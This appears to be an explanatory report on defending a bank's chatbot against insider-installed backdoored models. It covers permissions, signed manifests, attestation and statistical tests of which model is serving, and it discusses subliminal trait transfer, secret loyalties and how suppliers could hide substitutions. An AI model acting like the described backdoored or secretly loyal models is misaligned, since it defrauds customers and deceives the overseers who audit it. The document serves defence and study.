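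Narrow permissions would stop the chatbot from changing a customer's contact number. A chatbot that answers questions about payments doesn't need to edit contact details, so the database should reject any request to do so, whichever model wrote it. The customer's login should also determine whose records the tools can reach. If the software lets the model supply the account number, B can request any customer's records.

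A check on outgoing replies would remove the link, since the address isn't on the bank's list. The programmer doesn't need to know the trigger to write this check. But it would miss a phone number unless the programmer had written it to cover those too.

Some banks will want their chatbot to update contact details. The app can then send a warning to the old number and ask the customer to confirm the change. The app has to compose the question from the actual request, because if B writes it, B can ask her to "confirm your current number", and she may well agree. Customers who have to confirm many harmless actions stop reading the questions, so it makes sense to save confirmation for the few that could cost them money.

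Confirmation doesn't help against the refund fraud described earlier, because the customer is the accomplice and will approve the payment. The bank instead needs the limit on refunds and a separate program that checks whether the shop charged twice.

All these controls fail if the insider can also rewrite them, so staff who can replace the model should not be able to change the permissions or filters. In a small company, though, one engineer may manage all three.

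### Passing a trait to later models

Companies often train a new chatbot on the output of an old one. If the backdoored model has been answering customers for a year, its replies may be used to train its successor, and putting the original model back won't undo that.

The simplest danger is that the collected conversations include some in which the backdoor fired, which are ordinary poisoned training examples. Five hundred fraudulent refunds would leave 500 such examples, twice the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed to poison their models. The comparison is loose because their models learned from the documents at an earlier stage of training.

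*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a model can also pass on traits through training data that shows no obvious sign of them. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on the research needed, summarises the experiment. A "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. A teacher with harmful tendencies could pass them on through written reasoning, even after the researchers had filtered out the obvious signs.

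This worked only if teacher and student shared the same base model, the network both started from. One way to understand why is to think of the teacher as the base model plus a small change to its weights. Training a student to imitate the teacher, even on meaningless numbers, shifts the student's weights partly in the direction of that change. If the student started from a different network, training on the same numbers shifts its weights in a different direction.

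The bank could easily meet this condition. B began as a copy of A, so if the bank also builds its next chatbot from A and trains it on B's replies, teacher and student have the same base. A new model from a different developer would probably be safe from this effect, but it might not be safe from Phantom Transfer, a related attack that works across model families. In that attack, a Gemma 3 model instructed to love the United Kingdom wrote short answers to general questions, and the researchers removed every explicit reference to the country. Other models, including GPT-4.1, still became more favourable to the country after training on the answers. The researchers couldn't identify what in the text transmitted the preference.

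Both experiments concern general attitudes, which the student shows without any trigger, so they don't establish that a dormant backdoor would pass to a successor through conversations in which it never fired. It might, but an attitude affects a model's ordinary replies, and a well-made backdoor is designed not to affect them.

The bank can protect itself by recording which model wrote each reply. If it later discovers that an insider swapped in a backdoored model, it can discard everything that model wrote and retrain from a trusted copy of the original. Without such a record, it would have to discard a year of conversations or accept some risk of training on the backdoored model's replies.

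### Secret loyalties

In the attacks described so far, somebody decides during training what B should do and when. In 2026, several researchers argued that a model could instead have a *secret loyalty*. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, written for that year's ICML machine learning conference, defines this as behaviour that advances the interests of a particular actor, the *principal*, without disclosure to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a government or an executive at an AI company.

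*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that secret loyalties differ from ordinary backdoors mainly in what the attacker specifies. An ordinary backdoor is a specified behaviour, such as approving a refund when a certain phrase appears, whereas a secret loyalty is a goal that the model works out how to serve. A bank's chatbot that was secretly loyal to a branch manager might play down complaints about his branch, recommend the products that earn him a bonus, and behave properly whenever a question looked like a test. Nobody would need to train it on each of those actions, but it would need to know who the manager was, what would benefit him and when it was safe to act.

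Such a loyalty could be active all the time or only after someone enters a password. If there is no password, searching for a trigger phrase may find nothing, because the behaviour depends on how the model interprets the situation.

Experiments so far have tested something much narrower. Lamerton and Roger describe their Qwen models as the first with a narrow secret loyalty. When they replaced the chosen politician with others in 100 test conversations, the models trained with examples of refusal each responded to the wrong politician at most once. The model trained without those examples did so 19 times, though scoring errors may account for about six of those. Its mistakes mostly involved politicians similar to the chosen one, as if it had become loyal to a type of politician. Auditors who could only talk to the models, and didn't know the politician's name, couldn't reliably tell them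 from ordinary ones.

Lamerton and Roger used the same method to train a fixed-trigger backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter model, which made it produce a set sentence about the politician whenever a certain phrase appeared. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70%. But at around 1,000 examples, the backdoor also fired on 21% of inputs without the phrase, and that rate fell to 1% only after 16,000. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would therefore need to train on more than 900 examples, which makes the gap somewhat smaller than it looks.

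These models still fall well short of the broader idea. Their trainers chose both the condition and the type of response, so the models never had to work out what would help the politician. The models were also less reliable in conversations unlike the ones in the main tests.

The position paper also cites the case of Grok 4, which was found in July 2025 to look up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this. The episode illustrates what favouring a principal might look like in a public product, but it isn't evidence that anybody installed a loyalty.

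IAPS judged in 2026 that models couldn't yet scheme for an attacker, but might soon be able to. Forethought expects catastrophic harm to become possible once AI matches human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model could then help build its successors and make them loyal too. Forethought thinks a model swap is probably the easiest way to install a secret loyalty at a company that can't reliably prevent swaps, and suspects that the leading AI companies couldn't reliably prevent them in January 2026. It gives no evidence for this suspicion, and calls its paper a rough research note.

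Some argue that the problem is manageable. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay that takes the danger seriously, argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires bad goals without anyone intending it. A secret loyalty has to serve somebody, so auditors could test for loyalty to each suspect. The essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, or 500 to 2,000 people if the list includes every insider with access to training at the leading companies. Models from different companies are also unlikely to serve the same principal, so they could check one another's work.

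The list of suspects is of little use to a bank, because its chatbot could have been backdoored to benefit any employee, supplier or criminal group, and an outside auditor would not recognise most of their names. It would be more practical for the bank to give the same sample of complaints to its chatbot and to another company's model, then compare the answers to see whether its chatbot consistently favours one party.

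Narrow permissions work against a model with a secret loyalty as well as one with a fixed trigger, because the bank doesn't have to predict what the model will do. They do much less to prevent slanted advice, which is all that a secret loyalty could produce in a chatbot that can only talk.

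## Hashes, signatures and approval records

Narrow permissions limit the harm model B can do once it is running. A bank can also try to keep B from starting by comparing the files a server is about to load with a record of the files the bank approved.

### A check before the model loads

The comparison relies on hashes. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, which programs usually display as 64 characters. There are about 10⁷⁷ such numbers, and although two different files could in theory share one, nobody has published a practical way to make a file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. However many versions of B the insider trains, none will have A's hash.

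On the day the bank approves A, a release engineer runs a program that hashes every file in the model package and writes the file names and hashes to a list called the *manifest*. The engineer then signs the manifest with a private key, which the engineer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. Changing one character in the manifest makes the signature invalid.

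Each time a server starts the chatbot, a checking program goes through four steps before the serving software loads anything:

1. It verifies the signature, using a public key that the bank installed beforehand, and confirms that the signer has authority to approve models.
2. It confirms that the list belongs to the model and version that should be in service.
3. It hashes the files on the server and compares the results with the list.
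4. It stops the start-up if a file differs, is missing or does not appear on the list.

If the insider overwrites A's weights with B's under the same file name, step 3 fails. If he points the configuration to a folder containing B, step 1 fails, because nobody with authority has signed a list for that folder. Copying A's signed list into the folder doesn't help, because B's files won't match it. If he adds a backdoored adapter beside the approved files, step 4 fails.

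The list has to cover the small files as well as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that worked against partial signing because it used templates and other auxiliary files that were left unsigned. Signing the whole package and verifying it when the model runs would prevent that attack, but the paper notes that public model repositories rarely work this way.

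Step 2 is easy to overlook. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that old versions still have valid signatures. An attacker who controls storage can supply an earlier signed release with a known fault, or a different model signed by the same people. At the bank, the different model might be an internal test model without the usual refusals. Kliukovkin therefore wants the check to specify the model's name and, where possible, its version. He considers how to guarantee that a version is recent enough an open question.

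He also argues that the check must block start-up whenever it can't finish, for instance because the signature file is missing or the checking program has crashed. Otherwise an attacker could defeat the check by deleting the signature. The drawback is that anyone who can damage the stored files can keep the chatbot offline. A setting that only logs a warning is useful while a company introduces the check, but it doesn't keep B out.

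Hashing a large file can add little time if it is done during the download. Kliukovkin tested this on a cloud server with 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%. The figures depend on the disk, but they suggest that time is a poor reason to skip the check.

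### When the insider controls part of the check

If the list of approved hashes is unsigned and the insider can edit it, he can replace the approved model's hashes with the backdoored model's, and every comparison will succeed. Signing the list prevents this only if he can't sign it himself.

The people who hold the signing key should therefore not be able to write to model storage. The bank can keep the key in a hardware device that produces signatures but never releases the key, so nobody can copy it. The bank can also set the checking program to accept a list only if two of three key holders have signed it. One dishonest holder then can't release B alone, and the bank can still release a model while one holder is on holiday.

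A second signature adds little protection if the second person signs without checking. People can't tell by looking at a hash which model it came from, so the insider could send a colleague the hash of B with A's test results, and the colleague wouldn't notice the mismatch. The second approver should therefore calculate the hashes independently, from the files that the testers ran. The approver also needs enough authority to refuse when an executive says the update is urgent.

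A record of every signature helps if somebody misuses a key anyway. The record should be append-only, which means that people can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without leaving evidence. A simple way to build one is to calculate a running hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the newest entry, hₙ₋₁ is the running hash before it, and H is the hash function. Because each running hash depends on all earlier entries, deleting an entry from March changes every running hash from that point on. An insider who administers the log could recalculate them all, so another department or an outside auditor should keep copies of recent values. Even with those copies, somebody can find an unauthorised signature only by comparing the log with the releases the bank meant to make.

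The insider may instead control the checking software. He could switch it off, make it log warnings instead of blocking, or install his own public key so that it accepts a backdoored model he has signed. In a proposed design for KServe, an open-source platform for serving models, Kliukovkin treats the storage as untrusted but trusts the cluster's policies, the server and the other programs that share the model's workspace. He accepts that someone who can rewrite the service's specification can defeat the check.

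His design also checks the files only once, when the service first starts. The verified files then sit on a disk that several programs may share, and an administrator with access to that workspace could change them afterwards. If only the main program restarts, it reads the files again without a new check. An insider at the bank may have this kind of access.

A different team should therefore run a second check from its own computers, with its own copy of the signed list. The team needs permission to read the files in service but not to change them. If it checks once a day at unpredictable times, an insider who installs a backdoored model can't count on restoring the approved model just before each inspection. This check only examines files on disk, so proving what a server has loaded into memory takes other methods.

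These controls raise the number of people the insider must recruit, but they do not stop a conspiracy that includes enough key holders and the second team.

### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

For the signed list, a bank can use OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an OMS signature as a separate file that contains the hash of every file in the package, optional notes and a signature over the whole list. Because this file is separate, publishers can sign a model without changing its files. The format works with a company's own keys and certificates or with Sigstore.

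CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, explains why one list is better than a signature for each file. With separate signatures, a package can mix versions, such as new weights with an old tokenizer, even though each file is correctly signed. The list also lets users check only the files they need, which is convenient when a publisher offers the same weights in several formats. A bank that uses this option has to include the chat template in its check.

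Sigstore is a free system that lets developers sign software without guarding a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a developer or an automated training job can use it to sign a model. The signer first proves its identity through OpenID Connect, a standard way of logging in to one service with an account from another. A certificate authority then issues that identity a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a log, where users can still verify them after the certificate expires.

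This reduces the danger of a stolen key but moves some of the risk to the login. An insider who can act as the bank's release job can obtain a valid certificate for B. The log makes the signature visible but doesn't block it. Sigstore presents the log as a way to keep a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name, but this depends on someone at the bank noticing an entry that matches no planned release. A bank may also not want to publish when it updates its chatbot and which account signed. OMS supports private Sigstore installations, which avoid this, though the bank then has to keep the insider from controlling the log.

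NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption. It has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a free program that checks whether the files match. NVIDIA also advises customers to check the program's hash, since a tampered program could report a match for any files. In NVIDIA's published instructions, customers get the certificate from its website. A bank should download it once, confirm that it is genuine and store it safely, because an attacker who replaced the model, signature and certificate together could make the altered files pass the check.

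NVIDIA signs models just before publication. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model after training ends and before it is signed, and recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. The bank has the same gap if the testers finish on Monday and the release engineer signs on Friday.

Google's model repository, Kaggle, has gone less far. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists it among the repositories that have integrated OMS, but describes only a prototype that signed models automatically as users uploaded them. Such a signature identifies the uploader's account and would be just as valid if the uploader had already added a backdoor.

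Signature checking lags behind signing. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that enforcement during download was still manual. Red Hat ships a tool that can verify OMS signatures on Kubernetes, a system for running programs on groups of servers, but only for services that somebody has labelled for checking. An insider who can start a service without the label would presumably avoid the check. Kliukovkin's proposal to build the check into KServe was under review at the time.

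### Build records and inventories

A signed list identifies the approved files. It doesn't explain how anyone made them, which an investigator would want to know about model B.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework for recording how software was built. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) summarises an SLSA record as covering the resulting file, the system that built it, the build instructions and settings, and the other components that went into it. At the stricter levels, the build system generates and signs the record, so the engineer who starts a job can't simply write a false one.

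in-toto is a more general framework for signed statements about individual steps in a supply chain. One statement might report that a certain team tested the file with a given hash, and another that a certain machine compressed it. SLSA records commonly use the in-toto format, and so does the list inside an OMS signature.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies these ideas to training. Its proposed records cover the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, the main training settings, the hardware, the start and end times, and the hash of the finished model. Each record includes the hash of the file it describes, so attaching A's record to B would cause a mismatch. If the bank accepted only models with such a record, signed by its own training system, the insider would have to corrupt that system or get B through it in a job that looked normal.

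Inventories serve the simpler purpose of recording what the chatbot consists of. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, have extensions for models, datasets and configurations. People often call such a list an AI bill of materials. Some tools build one by inspecting running services. One of them, kBs-aibom, separates declared details from those it inferred or couldn't resolve. That distinction matters because a declaration copied from the registry would list model A while the server ran model B.

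| System | What somebody signs | What a valid signature proves | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | The names and hashes of the files in a package | A particular key or identity vouched for these exact files | NVIDIA signs all its models in NGC; Kaggle has tried a prototype |
| Sigstore | The hash of a file or list, with a short-lived certificate | Which login or automated job signed, with an entry in a log | An option in OMS; also supports signed build records for ordinary software |
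| SLSA | A record of how a system built a file | Which build system vouched for that history | Established for ordinary software; still mostly a proposal for models |
| in-toto | A statement about one step | Who made the statement, and about which file | The format for the list in OMS signatures |
| CycloneDX and SPDX inventories | Nothing by default, though a company can sign the file | If signed, who vouched for the inventory | Extensions and tools for AI exist |

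In a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, Sharif objects that existing tools each cover a single stage. He proposes one chain of signed records from the training data to the chatbot's individual replies. The draft is an individual proposal, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

### Why compression and fine-tuning change the hash

A strict check would also reject many legitimate models. Compressing or fine-tuning A changes its stored weights, so the new version has a different hash, which the original signature doesn't cover.

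CoSAI proposes signing a model again after every change and linking each signature to the previous one. When an engineer at the bank compresses A, the conversion system signs a record of the job that includes the hashes of the approved original and the new file. A reviewer or the checking program can use this record to trace the file on the server back to the model that the bank tested. The chain of signatures grows longer if several companies each adapt a model, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods for combining many parties' signatures quickly become complicated.

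An insider who runs the compression could create a false record by feeding in the approved model A, discarding the result, and signing a statement that links A to a compressed copy of the backdoored model B. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) makes this argument about compressed models in public repositories, where the person who compresses a model can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest one. To establish that the compressed file came from the approved model, somebody else has to repeat the compression and compare the hashes.

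Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders could check popular models by reproducing their files. They took the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained model weights. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data used to guide the compression were in principle available. None recorded the full software environment of the conversion, so none met the study's standard for independent checking. The researchers still managed to reproduce some of the files by trial and error.

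The environment can change the hash because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps two significant digits can get two different answers for 3.5 × 3.5 + 0.3. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 12, then 12.3, which rounds to 12. If it multiplies and adds in a single operation, it gets 12.55, which rounds to 13. Processors and compilers differ in the same way at much higher precision. These tiny differences can lead the compression program to choose different scales for some groups of weights, which changes the hash completely. The effect on quality was negligible in the one model that Liu and Tsai tested, where perplexity was 10.750 with one method and 10.744 with the other.

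They then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories. The models' description pages gave enough information to reproduce only one. Seven matched exactly on a standard server processor once they also supplied the publisher's choice of precision for each table of weights and used a suitable compiler setting. They could not recreate the calibration data, even from the same text. None of its 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly, and using the recreated data changed 141 of the model's 335 tables. The bank should therefore keep the original calibration file and include its hash in the record.

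A bank that compresses its own models is in a better position than these outsiders because it can record everything. In all 16 configurations Liu and Tsai tried, running the same program ten times on the same machine produced an identical file every time. A second team at the bank could repeat each conversion on a matching machine, from its own copy of A, and refuse to sign if the hashes differ. This would expose the insider who substituted B, but not a compression-activated backdoor planted by the original publisher, because an honest repeat would produce the same harmful file.

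Fine-tuning is hard to repeat exactly, so anyone relying on the record of a fine-tuning job usually has to trust the system that ran it. It is sensible to treat the fine-tuned version as a new model, test it again and have two people approve it. Otherwise an insider could fine-tune a backdoor into an approved model and describe the result as a routine fine-tune.

### What a valid signature leaves open

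A valid signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is free of backdoors. If A already contained a backdoor and the tests missed it, the bank would sign A in good faith. The checking program would then block any unsigned change to A, including one that removed the backdoor.

CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can add a signed claim about these, such as the model's score on a test. The signature makes it hard to alter the claim or deny making it, but the claim can still be wrong. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* also cautions against treating build records or inventories as proof that a system is safe or that a human with authority approved it.

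CoSAI is less careful elsewhere, when it writes that signatures completely eliminate the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. Signatures prevent undetected alterations if the customer checks them properly, but a distributor can still supply the wrong model, as in Kliukovkin's example of an old signed version.

Signatures work well against model swaps because any file other than the approved one should be rejected, whether or not anyone can detect a backdoor in it.

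### What IAPS recommends, and the problem of training

IAPS regards hashes of the weights as the most promising defence against model swaps. It recommends that developers sign checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, and verify their provenance at each stage of development. Once a model is in service, the developer should periodically compare its hash with the approved one, ideally through a hardware-protected channel.

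IAPS also recommends requiring more than one person to authorise a release and having somebody independent verify that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. The log should record who approved the release, what tests took place and how the model should behave. After an incident, an investigator could then compare the chatbot's conduct with a description written before anyone had reason to dispute it. For training data, IAPS recommends storage that nobody can overwrite and logs of every change.

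IAPS concedes that protecting a model during training is much harder. Training changes the weights at every step, so there is no stable hash to compare them with. An insider who alters the weights halfway through leaves a file that looks like any other intermediate version.

One possible remedy is to store a snapshot of the model at every training step, along with the data and settings that produced it, so that an auditor could examine the sequence. For a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, 10,000 steps would take up 1.4 million gigabytes for the weights alone. Another possible remedy is to make training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun part of it and compare results. IAPS says both need more research.

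This matters less to a bank that installs a finished model than to the company that trained it. The bank is exposed when it fine-tunes the model itself. It can sign the starting model, the training data and the fine-tuned model, but what happens during fine-tuning depends on the training system and the people who administer it.

IAPS also admits that its measures slow people down, which discourages companies from adopting them. It wants NIST, the US standards institute, to write voluntary standards with three levels for developers of the most advanced models. The lowest level would defend against disgruntled employees and criminal groups with about ten experienced people and budgets of up to $1 million, and the highest would defend against the most capable states. A single dishonest engineer at a bank would fall within the lowest level.

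### Standards and legal duties

NIST's voluntary guidance *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommends that producers supply hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components. Organisations that acquire a model should verify its integrity and provenance before using it, and test it for malicious content. The guidance also recommends protecting weights and configuration data from unauthorised changes.

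OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives similar advice in the supply-chain section of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*. It recommends using models from verifiable sources, checking their integrity with signatures and file hashes, and keeping an up-to-date inventory of components. This advice mainly concerns bad components from outside rather than a later swap by an insider.

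Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires *high-risk* AI systems, those used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against poisoned training data and tampered pretrained components. A company might use hashes, signatures or approval by two people as evidence that it complied, though the Article doesn't prescribe them.

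These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

A chatbot that answers questions about payments would probably not count as high-risk, but one that helps decide who gets a loan could. Even for the loan chatbot, the phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a hacker more naturally than an employee who misuses legitimate access. The Article doesn't mention insiders, though the general requirement for appropriate cybersecurity may well cover them.

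## Checking which model is actually answering

A signed list with matching hashes proves that the right files were on disk at the time of the check, but not that those files produce the replies. An insider at the bank can still alter what a server holds in memory, or route customers to a second server that runs model B, while model A stays in storage with the correct hash.

A bank that rents its model has no file to hash, because it only exchanges text with the supplier's servers through an API, a connection between the two companies' programs. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that suppliers also have a commercial reason to substitute models, since a smaller or compressed one costs less to run. A swap by one of the supplier's employees would be just as invisible to the bank.

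Suppliers can miss faults in their own service too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded its chatbot's replies for weeks before anyone detected them. The bugs affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

### Hardware attestation

*Attestation* is a signed statement, often produced by hardware, of what a machine has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a program and its memory from everything else on the machine, including the administrator's software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Its hardware encrypts the weights and the customers' messages in the processor's memory and on the links between chips, and blocks the host's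 software from reading or altering them.

At the bank, attestation could work in four steps:

1. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The result is the *measurement*.
2. The processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces its own signed report.
3. A separate computer, which different staff control, verifies the signatures and compares the measurement with the value the bank approved.
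4. If everything matches, that computer releases the keys the server needs to decrypt model A and to read customers' messages. Otherwise it releases nothing.

The last step makes the report useful against an insider who controls the router. If the bank's app encrypts each message so that only an approved server can read it, a second server running B can't decrypt the messages the insider routes to it.

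The measurement covers the software present at launch, which may not include the weights. Cai and colleagues note that a customer needs verifiable measurements of the weights as well as the serving software. The bank can solve this by building the check of its signed list into the measured software, so that an insider who removed the check would change the measurement. The software must also refuse new adapters or templates while running, because a launch measurement doesn't record later changes. Like a signature, attestation can't reveal a backdoor that A already had when the bank approved it.

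According to Cai and colleagues, this method shifts trust from the supplier's honesty to the hardware manufacturer's integrity. The bank also has to trust whoever sets the approved measurement, since an insider who can edit that value can get a server running B accepted.

The hardware also has known weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an outsider rarely has but a data-centre technician might.

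The slowdown from this protection seems acceptable. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without the protection. With one request at a time, the protection reduced output by about 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a busy chatbot runs, output fell by under 3%, although the wait for the first token grew from 68 to 79 milliseconds. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that protected processors without a GPU can sometimes do the same work more cheaply than protected H100s.

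Availability is a bigger obstacle for a bank that rents its model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google Cloud sells protected virtual machines, but its service for renting Gemini and other models doesn't offer attestation through the API. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such protection for their models. The bank could instead run an open model on protected machines it rents and configures itself.

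Researchers have proposed designs that need less special hardware. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), a small trusted program on the processor checks calculations that an ordinary GPU returns. *AttestLLM* (2025), meant for models on phones and similar devices, looks for a hidden watermark in the model and blocks any model without it. A watermark is a riskier test than a hash here because B began as a copy of A and might keep the watermark through further training.

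### Comparing replies with a trusted copy

Without attestation, the bank can still compare the service's replies with those of a copy it trusts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this that needs only text. The tester sends the same prompts to both models, several times each because replies vary, and estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

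MMD(P, Q) = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)]

P is the trusted copy's distribution of prompts and replies, and Q is the service's. The prompt-reply pairs z and z′ are drawn independently from P, and w and w′ are drawn independently from Q. E means the average over all such draws. The function k, called the kernel, measures how similar two pairs are. In the version that worked best, k is zero if the prompts differ, and otherwise counts the positions where the two replies have the same token.

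The formula therefore adds up the similarity within each model's replies and subtracts twice the similarity between the models. Suppose the tester uses one prompt that is always answered "yes" or "no". The trusted copy answers "yes" 50% of the time, and the service does so 70% of the time. Two replies from the copy then agree 50% of the time, two from the service agree 58% of the time, and one from each agree 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the two models were identical, it would be zero.

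Real samples give a value slightly off zero even for identical models. To judge whether a value is too large to be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate the value each time. If very few shuffles give a value as large as the original, the models probably differ.

Counting matches by position can fail to distinguish models that give different answers. Suppose one model answers "fee waived" half the time and "charge upheld" the other half, while another splits its answers evenly between "fee upheld" and "charge waived". Both models use each word equally often in each position, so the MMD is zero even though they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the kernel detects common changes with few samples.

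The test used 25 prompts made from Wikipedia snippets and an average of ten replies to each. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. It also detected a fine-tuned Llama model more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts weren't. This is mildly encouraging because B is also a fine-tuned copy, but the clean examples in its training make it harder to detect.

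Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one model at one supplier, and together they covered four Llama models and nine suppliers. Eleven gave replies that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published. Replies from one of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the original Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A single audit cost less than $1.

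Compression or different software can produce the same result, so it isn't evidence of sabotage. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that he did the work at Stanford and that no supplier saw the results before publication.

### Suppliers who try to hide a substitution

Cai and colleagues tested such methods against a supplier who wants to avoid detection. Programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than guessing at telling compressed models from the originals. When only 20% of the replies came from the compressed model, the MMD test flagged the service about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. A dishonest supplier could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the chatbot its name doesn't help, because a system prompt can override the answer and B would give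 A's name anyway.

An insider who controls the bank's router can mix replies in the same way. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats small shares of substituted replies as the hard case. It also notes that an honest supplier's temperature (a setting for how random the replies are), system prompt or serving software may differ from the tester's, and that suppliers usually don't document these choices. A test that compares the service with only one configuration can mistake such differences for a substitution.

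Newer tests are designed to ignore settings such as temperature. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of requests a supplier has sent to a different model. The estimate was 4% after a slight change of temperature and 53% after a complete switch to another base model. The second figure is well below the true 100%, but clearly higher than the first. The test raised an alarm for the complete switch 78% of the time.

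*Model fingerprints* are sets of answers that distinguish one model from another. *KBF* (2026) builds them from numerical facts that a model only just gets right, since another model is likely to get different ones wrong. In tests, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on unchanged models. It also found that 7 of 28 endpoints run by unofficial resellers were inconsistent with the models advertised. For chatbots with tools, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools a model chooses in a set of test situations.

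These fingerprints work well for detecting a cheaper model sold under an expensive model's name, but poorly for detecting B, because B has almost the same knowledge as A and should call the same tools when the trigger is absent. Some fingerprinting methods are also designed to tolerate small changes, so that they still identify a model after a minor update.

### Detecting any change in the weights

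Other tests are designed to detect changes of any size. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists backdoors planted by insiders among the reasons to monitor a service. Its method uses *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities that come with it. These vary a little between identical requests, so the tester compares averages from different times.

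The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Training usually adjusts all of a model's weights, so it slightly shifts the model's responses even to prompts unrelated to the training examples. The tester therefore doesn't need to know B's trigger, or even what the backdoor does.

The table compares this method with two others on 290 altered versions of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The score is the chance that a test rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

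| Method | Average score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD on 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The alterations were fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, adding random noise and removing some weights. None was a backdoor. LoRA adapters were much harder to detect than full fine-tuning because they change the weights far less. After one training step on a small model, the difference was about 3,000-fold. A useful backdoor should need more than one step, but an attacker who knows about the monitoring could choose a small adapter and stop training as soon as the backdoor works.

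Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. The later method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* works without them, using prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. A model chooses each token with a probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the token's score and T is the temperature. If two tokens are tied, the model picks each about half the time. If a change in the weights raises one score by 0.05, then at a temperature of 0.01 the odds become e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1. The model then picks that token almost every time, which the tester can see from the text alone.

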